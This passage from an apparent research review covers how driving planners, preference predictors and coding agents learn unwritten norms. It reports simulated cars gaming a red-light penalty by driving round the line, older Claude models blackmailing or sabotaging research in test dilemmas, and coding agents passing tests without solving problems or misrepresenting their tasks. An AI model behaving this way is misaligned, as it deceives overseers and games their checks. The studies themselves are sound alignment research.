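Huang and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no measure of compliance makes no allowance for reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. They therefore ranked their rules so that a car may break a lower one to keep a higher one. But they trained on each rule separately, so they did not test what happens when rules conflict. Under a ranking, a driver could cross a solid line to pass a stopped van only if a rule against holding up traffic ranked above the rule about the line, and that order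 would be wrong on a blind bend.

### Traffic signs without training

Most learned planners get no specific training on traffic signs. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested how well such planners obey them. They put 34 kinds of sign on real Moscow road layouts in a simulator, and designed many of the scenes so that ignoring the sign offered an advantage, such as a shorter route through a no-entry sign. A planner passed if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination.

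The standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time, where passing required both arrival and obedience. CaRL, which learned by reinforcement learning to complete routes, reached its destination in 74% of scenes, more often than any other standard planner, but it had the lowest pass rate.

The planners had no explicit access to the rules, so these scores do not show that they detected the signs and ignored them. Smirnova and colleagues had to add an input for signs before they could train PlanT-2, an imitation-trained planner, to obey them. After fine-tuning on rule-abiding drives, PlanT-2's pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. In most of its remaining failures, the car obeyed the sign but did not reach its destination.

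To check that the planner was responding to the signs, the researchers hid their meaning in 580 scenes but left the plates in place as unidentified objects. The pass rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, but compliance at crosswalks stayed at 100%, presumably because the planner could still rely on the road markings and the pedestrians.

The rule-abiding drives came from planners with the sign rules built in, so the method works for written rules but offers no obvious way to teach unwritten norms.

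### Conventions that emerge from self-play

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving examples. The policy they studied most closely had 57 years of simulated experience. Its reward covered reaching waypoints, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and in lane, stopping at red lights, and driving smoothly. It did not cover who should give way at a junction or whether to stop for someone waiting to cross.

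The researchers then built scenes to see which conventions had emerged anyway.

| Situation | Scenes | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| Car starts in the wrong lane for its turn | 128 | Changed lanes before turning in all but one |
| Cars meet where a side road has a stop line | 63 | Never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% |
| Pedestrian waits at a crosswalk | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
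| Pedestrian is already crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, drove across in front in 15% |

The policy probably learned to turn from the correct lane because turning across another lane risks a collision, which the reward penalised. But it changed lanes for left turns only one to three seconds beforehand.

At the junctions, hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one scene, so the policy seems to have ignored them. Copies of one policy can work out who goes first without stop lines because they have practised together for years. But a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait, and may not brake if it doesn't.

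The cars also learned to avoid the red-light penalty without stopping. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that touched it. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA, and in about 16% of them the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA penalises a car that is still entering the junction when the light changes, even if it has already crossed the line.

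A review of 117 stop-sign violations was more favourable to the policy. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with, and in 24% it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place. The remaining 14% were dangerous. Sisask and colleagues had deliberately treated stop lines as give-way lines in training, so much of what the CARLA benchmark counted as violations was behaviour they wanted.

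### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, kept self-play but added a small amount of recorded driving. The basic reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also trained a separate model by behavioural cloning, and penalised the self-play policy π for differing from this model τ:

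loss = self-play loss + λ × D(τ, π)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a car can brake or carry on, and the cloned model gives braking a probability of 0.8. The divergence is 0.03 if the self-play policy gives braking a probability of 0.7, and 1.36 if it gives 0.1. The policy can therefore depart from the human example, but a large departure must bring enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

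Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes, where the other road users moved exactly as they had in the recordings. The comparison included SMART, an imitation model trained on much more data. The realism score measures how closely a policy's driving resembles the recordings overall.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
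| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play plus human example | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

SMART scored highest on realism, a measure of how human-like the driving is, but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data. But the 30-minute policy left the road more often than the policy trained only by self-play.

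The clearest effect of the human data was more courteous driving. In the videos, policies that used it kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions. They also took longer to finish an average trip, 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Reinforcement learning usually gives early rewards more weight than late ones, which encourages a policy to hurry more than people generally do.

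Cornelisse and colleagues did not count how often the policies gave way, so the evidence for these conventions is less precise than the collision rates. The replayed road users also could not respond to the policy. The demonstrations were the paths of Waymo's cars, chosen because they were usually the best in each recording, so the experiment does not show how learning from ordinary drivers would have affected the policy.

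### What a 0.0% violation rate means

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, inferred rules from recorded traffic and then made a planner follow them. Their method gives each small movement, from a situation s to the next situation s′, a cost φ. It fits the costs so that movements common in the recordings become cheap:

p(s′ | s) ∝ exp(−φ(s, s′))

The planner then looks for a fast route using only movements with a penalty of no more than 0.05. Geng and colleagues trained the system on part of inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions, and report that it broke the learned constraint 0.0% of the time, including on motorways in the highD recordings and roundabouts in rounD.

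This measure counts a movement as a violation if the constraint gives it a penalty above 0.05, and the planner has to avoid those same movements. A planner that works properly will therefore score close to zero under any constraint, even one that permits tailgating.

The rate also barely distinguishes good methods from bad ones. On a second inD recording, all four methods compared scored between 0.00% and 0.08%. The planner did worse on other measures. It broke a separate rule about keeping at least 10 metres from the vehicle in front 4.6% of the time on highD and 4.7% on rounD. Its positions also differed from the recorded drivers' by an average of 79 metres, although some difference is natural for a planner trying to save time.

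The 0.0% result shows that the planner can apply the learned constraint on unfamiliar roads. Judging whether the constraint is a good one would require an outside standard, such as reviewers' judgements of the same manoeuvres.

### Why compliance and similarity scores conflict

Scoring a driving policy on compliance with traffic rules wrongly penalises it for crossing a solid line to pass a stopped van, and scoring it on similarity to the recorded driver wrongly rewards it for copying that driver's tailgating.

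*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the first of these problems in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes. Its rule-based score combines safety, traffic rules, progress, comfort and lane keeping. Trained human drivers scored only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1, losing marks mainly for lane keeping and slow progress. A driver who stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds gets zero for lane keeping, which can easily happen when passing a stopped vehicle.

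The researchers paired human driving paths with alternatives. In 663 pairs, one path kept to its lane and the other made more progress, and the annotator preferred the human's choice in 608 of them. Another 503 pairs differed only in progress, and the annotator preferred the human path in 304. Scoring paths by their similarity to the human's would have favoured the worse path in the other 199. The annotator was the paper's main author, so these preferences are one specialist's opinions.

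NAVSIM's second version tries to avoid unfair penalties by checking what the human did. *CLOVER* (2026) gives the rule for each measure m:

score = 1 if m(human) = 0, otherwise m(policy)

If the human driver also scored zero, the policy gets full marks. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), this removes false penalties caused by annotation errors or by manoeuvres the situation required. But it also removes penalties for bad habits, because the formula doesn't account for why the human broke the rule. If the recorded driver drifted out of lane while looking at a phone, the policy can drift too without losing marks.

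This forgiveness can also affect training. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) traced these altered scores into the training labels for GTRS, a system that learns to score possible paths. When the human scored zero on a rule, every candidate path in that scene received full marks for that rule. Paths that crossed the line carefully and recklessly therefore had the same label for the rule, although their safety scores might still differ.

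*Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measures "humanness" and rule compliance separately, then combines them with other scores into one ranking. This does not solve the problem either, because the humanness score is based on comfort and distance from the lane's centre, so a driver who moves over to pass a van would lose points here too.

A simulation of the UK Highway Code in *Mind the Gaps* (2025) instead records a violation and then checks whether it can be excused, for example if someone speeds because of a medical emergency. The violation stays on record even when it is excused, but programmers have to specify the acceptable excuses.

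### Asking people whether a departure was reasonable

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) came closest to scoring compliance and human judgement together. They searched more than 300,000 clips for moments when human drivers scored badly on rule-based measures, then asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in context. Annotators judged 15.3% of the resulting 33,577 two-second samples to be failures.

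The annotators accepted about 85% of the human driving that the rules had marked down. A similarity score would have treated the other 15% as correct. These shares apply only to the difficult moments that Sun and colleagues selected.

They used the judgements to train a vision-language model to decide which rules matter in a scene. If annotators approved of a sample that scored badly on a rule, the training label said that the rule did not apply. The final score is a weighted average of the rules that remain:

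S = Σ g w s / Σ g w

For each rule, s is the score, w is the normal weight, and g is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a car passes a van and scores 0 for lane keeping, 1 for progress and 1 for comfort, all with equal weight. The ordinary average is 0.67. If the model sets g to 0 for lane keeping, the average becomes 1.

Sun and colleagues tested how often each measure ranked a reasonable sample above an unreasonable one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. NAVSIM's rule-based score did so 58% of the time and DriveJudge 79%. The researchers could not test a similarity score this way, because such a score takes the human's driving as correct by definition. With a fixed pass mark, DriveJudge classified up to 84% of the samples correctly, but approving every sample would have achieved 77%.

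On a version of Song and colleagues' pairs, DriveJudge agreed with people's preferences 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the rule-based score and 71% for the score based on similarity to the human driver's path. Each pair included that path, so the similarity score would always have chosen it, and its 71% is how often people preferred the driver's path.

DriveJudge also has limitations. Annotators saw only driving that had scored badly on some rule, so they would never have seen a bad habit that no rule covered. Dropping a rule also discards information about how the driver broke it, such as whether the car crossed the line by half a metre or by its full width. Sun and colleagues suggest using DriveJudge as a reward for training policies. A policy trained that way might learn to exploit whatever the annotators missed, much as the cars in Tartu learned to drive round the red-light line.

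## How much of an expert standard can be put into words

Sun and colleagues trained DriveJudge on annotators' verdicts about when a traffic rule should count. They could instead have asked the annotators to write down their criteria and had a language model apply them. Written criteria are easier to inspect and correct, so they would be the better choice if they captured what the annotators had in mind. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a shared human judgement such criteria capture.

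The researchers collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made about them. For example, software maintainers had merged or rejected a proposed change, conferences had accepted papers, and readers had upvoted stories. Most of these judgements are votes and other totals, and about 16 million are individually recorded. The researchers turned this material into 42 tasks. In each task, a predictor has to work out which texts people preferred.

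### Predicting judgements with and without written criteria

Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors. The program-only predictor uses checks that a computer can run, such as whether a software change breaks a test that used to pass. The criteria predictor adds standards written in plain language, which a language model applies to each text. For pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), the criteria include that the change has a single purpose and that its message explains what changed and why. The full model is a language model trained on the texts and the recorded judgements. It can also use the criteria scores, but it has to learn whatever the criteria leave out from the examples.

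Most of the criteria came from language models, which compared preferred and rejected texts and proposed how they differed. Others came from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

The researchers scored each predictor by its AUC. Take one preferred text and one rejected text at random. The AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks the preferred one higher, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The articulated share is the part of the full model's improvement over guessing that the criteria predictor also achieves:

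articulated share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The other 43% is the articulability gap, the part of the shared judgement that the full model predicts but the written criteria do not. The table gives the same calculation for six tasks.

| What people decided | Programs only | Programs and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
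|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which stories to upvote | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Which research papers to cite | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Which pull requests to merge | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Which jokes to upvote | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which public comments an agency answers | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Which programming answers to upvote | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |

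For jokes, programs alone captured about half of what the full model did, and adding criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal raised that to 85%. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to put into words.

### Merged pull requests

Of these tasks, the pull request task is the closest to the programmers' norms in this report. There, programs alone captured only about a quarter of what the full model did. One reason is that the tests seldom separated good changes from bad. Only 1.8% of pull requests broke a test that had been passing, and maintainers rejected 19.4% of those, compared with 15.4% of all pull requests.

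The articulability gap for merges was 28%, the widest of any coding task. On three tasks about answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, the gap was between 8% and 12%. A task about solutions to programming competitions had almost no gap.

The 28% is provisional, because the full model for this task had a different design from the others and read only the beginning of many pull requests. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.684 for the criteria and 0.727 for the full model, which makes the articulated share 81% and the gap 19%.

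Both figures probably miss much of what maintainers expect. The researchers tested the predictors on projects that were not in the training data, so the full model could learn only conventions that many projects share. The texts also included only a pull request's title, description and changed lines. A programmer breaks a norm by writing ten new lines instead of calling an existing helper function, but a reader could rarely tell from those lines, because the helper is elsewhere in the project.

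Projects differ greatly in what they accept. In one analysis, a pull request's project alone predicted whether it was merged with an AUC of 0.706, compared with 0.632 for programs and criteria together. A merge is also an imperfect sign of quality. Spangher and colleagues note that it reflects the maintainers' priorities and timing as well as the code, and the maintainers could see who had written the code.

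### Whether better criteria or judges would close the gap

A gap could mean that the researchers had not found the right criteria. For the stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it was levelling off at about 0.668.

To estimate what a longer search would add, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Let G be the improvement from the search so far, and let μ be the share of proposals in the last round that nobody had made before. If the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first, the criteria still missing should add no more than

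G × μ / (1 − μ)

The search for story criteria raised the AUC by 0.015. If half the proposals in the last round were new, the missing criteria could add at most another 0.015, far less than the 0.127 gap between the criteria and the full model.

Under this bound, the missing criteria could still account for the whole gap on four tasks, including which press releases journalists pick up, and Spangher and colleagues do not count those gaps as unwritten preference. They did not search for missing criteria on the three Stack Overflow tasks, so part of the gap there may come from criteria that nobody looked for. They also did not ask specialists in any of the fields to write a rubric for the study, and an experienced maintainer might well have done better than the search.

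The language model that applied the criteria, which the researchers call the judge, might also have been too weak. But it had 31 billion parameters, while the full model was usually a version of Llama with 8 billion, so the full model's advantage did not come from size. On two tasks the researchers tried seven judges from different developers. Combining all seven raised the AUC by no more than 0.005 over the best one. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge raised the AUC by up to 0.05, but only on peer review, where a gap of 0.08 remained. The judges were all open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and today's strongest models might do better with the same criteria.

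### Whether the full model relied on irrelevant cues

A model trained on judgements can learn any cue that predicts them, even one unrelated to quality. To look for such cues, the researchers scrambled the words of each text and checked whether a criterion still separated preferred texts from rejected ones. If it did, it was probably responding to length or vocabulary, regardless of its name. They also compared texts that shared a suspected cue, and asked a language model whether each cue had anything to do with quality. To test these checks, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and the checks detected the planted cue.

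Spangher and colleagues then removed from the full model's scores everything that the irrelevant cues could predict. On the stories, adjusting for 70 cues lowered the model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above that of the criteria. But the adjusted model stayed ahead of the criteria on only three of the thirteen tasks they tested this way. They consider the adjustment too harsh, because it also removes real quality that happens to accompany a cue. If longer stories tend to be better, for example, correcting for length removes some of what readers liked. The objection is fair, but it remains unclear how much of the gap between the full model and the criteria on the other ten tasks comes from a real standard and how much from irrelevant cues.

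In two cases, part of the full model's lead over the criteria seems to have come from factors other than the quality of the text. The time and order in which people posted stories predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. Among stories posted at similar points in a discussion, the model's lead was about 30% smaller, so 57% probably understates how much of the readers' taste the criteria captured. With press releases, the lead fell from 0.107 to 0.065 when the researchers compared only releases from the same company, because some of what the model had learned was which companies journalists write about.

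### What the written criteria missed

The researchers examined texts that the full model judged correctly and the criteria did not. On a mathematics site, the criteria rewarded complete, self-contained derivations. Only 19% of the accepted answers that the criteria underrated were of this kind, compared with 56% of similar accepted answers that both the model and the criteria rated well. Upvoted answers that the criteria underrated were often hints that left the rest to the person asking.

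Adding "give a hint" to the criteria would not have solved this, because hints were no more popular than other answers overall. The full model seems to have learned which hints people liked. A competent teacher can do the same, but rules such as "explain fully" or "leave something for the student" don't capture that ability.

In another experiment, a language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing how readers had voted. The researchers trained a predictor on these descriptions alone, and it kept 77% of the lead that a model trained on the stories themselves had over the criteria. So words can convey most of the relevant features of a particular story. The standard was unwritten in the sense that nobody had managed to write a general list of which features count and how much.

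Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. Ruling out alternatives is weaker than showing that people hold the missing standard and cannot state it. The gap may also contain bad habits, because a full model trained on merges learns whatever maintainers tend to accept, including things they would be embarrassed to defend.

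### Larger groups and separate communities

The gap tended to be wider when more people took part in each judgement. Across 28 tasks the rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean that the gap always widened as the number of people rose. In academic publishing, the criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about who wins prizes, 61% of what was predictable about which papers a conference accepts, and 58% for which papers other researchers cite.

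This fits Harry Collins's idea that a society holds some knowledge collectively, but the number of judges explains only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Most tasks with many judges are also popularity contests, in which people vote on what they happen to see. A prize jury reads everything on its list and often has to defend its choice, so its members have more reason to use criteria they can state.

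Some apparent gaps came from mixing groups with different standards. Spangher and colleagues studied which posts moderators removed from nine Reddit communities. When they fitted one set of weights to four communities devoted to long-form writing, the criteria predicted removals with an AUC of 0.606. Fitting the same criteria to each community separately raised the AUC to between 0.696 and 0.837. The criteria could express the moderators' standards, but the communities disagreed about which criteria mattered. This explanation has limits, because splitting by subfield did not help on eight other tasks, such as peer review. It may well apply to software projects, since each has its own maintainers.

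### Choosing by the written criteria

The researchers next tested how well someone would choose by relying on the criteria alone. They had the criteria predictor and the full model each select one text from groups that people had already chosen from, such as several answers to one question. The full model matched people's choices more often in 13 of 16 tasks. When the two predictors disagreed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often about which paper would be highly cited, and 1.4 times as often about which answer was accepted on the mathematics site.

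They also tried this on text written by language models, generating 18 responses to each prompt and mixing in real ones. On the written criteria, the response that the full model ranked first scored higher than about 70% of the responses. On the full model, the response that the written criteria ranked first scored higher than only about 60%. Choosing by the unwritten standard, as the full model does, therefore met the written standard better than choosing by the written standard met the unwritten one.

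For one prompt about a necromancer, a scene between a master and an apprentice ranked highest on the criteria, with full marks for rising tension and a satisfying payoff but none for voice. The full model ranked a first-person account with no dialogue highest, and that account had the opposite scores. Each predictor ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22.

No people judged the generated texts, so this experiment shows that the two predictors conflict but not which one better matches readers' preferences. Spangher and colleagues also only selected among finished texts and did not train a model to satisfy the criteria. Such training could move the model's writing much further from what people like.

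### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers use written criteria to train models. In reinforcement learning with a rubric, the model attempts a task, a second language model scores the attempt against each criterion, and the combined score becomes the reward. This lets developers reward work that no program can check.

Suppose a rubric for pull requests has three equally weighted criteria: the tests pass, the change has a single purpose, and the message explains the change. One attempt calls the project's existing helper function, and another duplicates that function in new code. Both meet all three criteria and score 1, so training doesn't favor calling the helper. If someone adds a fourth criterion, with equal weight, for reusing existing code, and the judge can see the rest of the project, the duplicate scores 0.75 and the other attempt still scores 1.

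That repair works because somebody noticed the omission and could describe it. The reward doesn't measure the parts of a standard that nobody has described, and training can make the model's work worse as a result. Spangher and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which showed that optimising a measure that omits part of the real goal can be worse than not optimising at all. For example, a model that is not rewarded for voice may sacrifice it to gain a little more tension.

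However, rubrics have an advantage over a model trained on past judgements, because the people writing them can leave out bad habits. If maintainers tend to approve large changes from their friends without much scrutiny, a model trained on merges may learn to predict those approvals, while a rubric favours friends only if someone writes that in. Anyone who disagrees with a criterion can also point to it and argue. Spangher and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the gap first, relying on written criteria where it is small, and keeping people involved where it is large.

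Peer review can help people apply a standard more consistently. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Constitutions and the reasons behind them

A rubric scores one kind of task, but a model such as Anthropic's Claude does thousands. Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) describe it on the podcast *Scaling Laws* as a 20,000-word document setting out the model's values, character and ethical framework. Anthropic uses the constitution both when training Claude on example responses and during reinforcement learning.

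A document of twenty thousand words cannot cover what a good cardiologist, bus driver and database engineer would each do in every situation. It can include an instruction to act as a conscientious professional would, but a model has to learn what such a professional would do from elsewhere, mainly from its training text. As in Gilbert Ryle's example of the chess player, a maxim helps only a reader who can already apply it.

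A constitution can add reasons. In a post on a method called model spec midtraining, Anthropic suggests that demonstrations of good behaviour often fail to carry over to new situations because they do not settle which principle the model should learn from them. The method first trains a model on documents that discuss what its written standard requires and why, and then on demonstrations, which should be easier to interpret correctly after that preparation.

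In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much adding reasons to examples helps. They were trying to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

The researchers generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The rate fell only to 15%. They then used extra instructions to generate new responses, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in all of the new responses, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasoning. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

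In an even smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas, even though the conversations look quite unlike the tests, in which the model itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test scores without a similar improvement elsewhere.

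Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of better writing. Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why several of their methods work, and that they developed them mostly on small and medium-sized Claude models.

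They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, although the documents and stories were not based on the test dilemmas. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results are consistent with the articulability gap. Spangher and colleagues asked whether a list of criteria could replace a model trained on people's judgements, while Kutasov and colleagues kept the examples and added explanations. The text that language models learn from also contains many arguments against blackmail, but the reasons for a particular project's conventions may exist only in its maintainers' conversations.

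The experiment also doesn't show that reasons teach a model when to break a rule. The tempting option in these dilemmas was always wrong, so a model that never broke a rule would have scored perfectly. The instructions that produced the best responses described an assistant that strongly opposes deviating from established guidelines. It objects openly to a rule it finds unjust, but leaves the decision to people. A driver with that attitude might stay behind the van even while objecting to the solid line.

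A fairer test for professional norms would include cases of both kinds. Researchers could train one copy of a model on records of drivers passing stopped vans, and another on the same records with the drivers' reasons attached. They could then put a lorry in the oncoming lane, or replace the van with a queue at a level crossing, and see which copy stays behind the line.

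## Coding agents: what maintainers reject and whether agents can learn it

In software, it is unusually easy to compare a written specification with the unwritten norms around it. The written part is the tests, which check whether the code does what somebody specified and which anyone can rerun. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then reads the change and decides whether to merge it. When a maintainer rejects code that passes the tests, as with the ten new lines for converting dates, the reason must be something the tests don't cover. It may be an unwritten norm or an ordinary bug.

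Open-source projects keep a public record of each proposed change, the reviewers' comments, the revisions and the final decision. Much of that record now covers changes proposed by coding agents, language models that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. The public dataset AIDev lists 930,292 pull requests from agents (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*).

### Maintainers judge code that passes its tests

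METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review agents' code that had already passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the agent gets a description and the project's code from before anyone had solved it.

Four maintainers from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by agents, covering 95 of the problems. They worked on GitHub, as they would for a real review, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

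The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used that figure as its baseline, so an agent whose solutions the maintainers would accept for 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, and the unadjusted scores were 35 points lower. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that pass the tests.

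Standards also vary between maintainers. Those in the study accepted 68% of the human changes, although someone on the project had once accepted every one of them. The disagreements were mostly about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to something they would merge. A model trained on merge decisions would therefore learn from many labels that another maintainer would have reversed.

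Maintainers could reject a change for not solving the problem, breaking other code, or being of poor quality. Poor quality included verbose code and code that ignored the project's standards, so most breaches of norms would fall into this category. If a change did not solve the problem, the tests had missed a bug, so part of the 24-point gap comes from weak tests.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than the Anthropic models.

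METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. The review was also slightly artificial, since the maintainers had no automated style checks and might have recognised some of the human changes. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

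Maintainers' acceptance rate also rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is fragile, because the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the agents people use now.

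### Newer models and criteria written by maintainers

Repeating the review on the same problems would be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommends that developers stop relying on the benchmark because it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems or solutions in training. OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro instead, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. So the written specification can be wrong as well as incomplete.

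For 2026 models, the closest equivalent to METR's study is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers wrote down in advance what would make them merge a solution, rather than reviewing every solution themselves.

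Some of their criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, a solution's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Tests check the code's behaviour, and a language model checks its style and design against written descriptions. Other programs check that the agent has not changed files it had no reason to touch. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, because a test that passes before the repair cannot show that the repair works.

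When Cognition published the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Stronger models have appeared since, and Cognition has revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, one revision gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, and the public leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

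These scores don't measure adherence to norms alone, because a solution can also get zero for code that doesn't work. But one of the published tasks shows a norm clearly. The agent had to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it wherever the project printed a warning. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently passed only the first line to LOG_WARNING and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The user would see the same text, but if a maintainer later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its output, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer's criteria therefore required the whole message to go through the function.

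The task's style guidelines didn't mention multi-line warnings. A competent programmer could infer the convention from the function's purpose, which nobody could do for a zigzag queue in NormGym. A model might follow a norm like this without having seen it enforced, provided it considers how somebody will maintain the code.

Each task's author checked the criteria by trying to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, and by trying to write a valid solution that the criteria would reject. FrontierCode can still only measure norms that a maintainer thought to write down. It would miss objections that occur to maintainers only when they see a particular change, and Spangher and colleagues' attempts to predict merges from written criteria suggest that such objections matter. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark rewards.

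### Why real pull requests fail

METR's maintainers had to decide on every change. Maintainers on GitHub can ignore one, and they often do.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects had merged 71% of them. The researchers sampled 600 unmerged pull requests and read the 562 that were still on GitHub to find the main reason each had not been merged. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) did the same for 326 bug fixes from the same dataset. The table groups both papers' categories.

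| Main reason | Ehsani and colleagues, all types of work | Alam and colleagues, bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No review, an unfinished review, inactivity or no explanation | 41% | 23% |
| Other work had replaced it or made it unnecessary | 25% | 30% |
| Failed tests, builds or deployment | 18% | 23% |
| Wrong or incomplete solution | 6% | 15% |
| Anything else, including most visible disputes about norms | 10% | 8% |

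Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 pull requests, of which 46 (about 8%) failed for reasons that look like breaches of a project's norms. In 24 of these, the maintainers did not want the feature or objected to how the agent had packaged it. One maintainer complained that there was too much to review and asked for smaller pull requests. In nine cases, the agent did not follow a reviewer's instructions; in seven, the description misrepresented the task; in four, there was a licensing problem; and in two, the agent submitted its work to the wrong branch.

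Alam and colleagues report that maintainers rejected 4.9% of the bug fixes after a review, even though the agent had responded to their comments. Their paper's breakdown by agent implies about 9%, so the figure is uncertain, but such rejections are a small minority either way.

These shares probably understate the role of norms, because a maintainer who finds a pull request irritating may leave it unanswered. Silence was also the sanction in Wynn and colleagues' experiment, but on GitHub an outsider cannot tell whether silence is a sanction or the maintainer is away.

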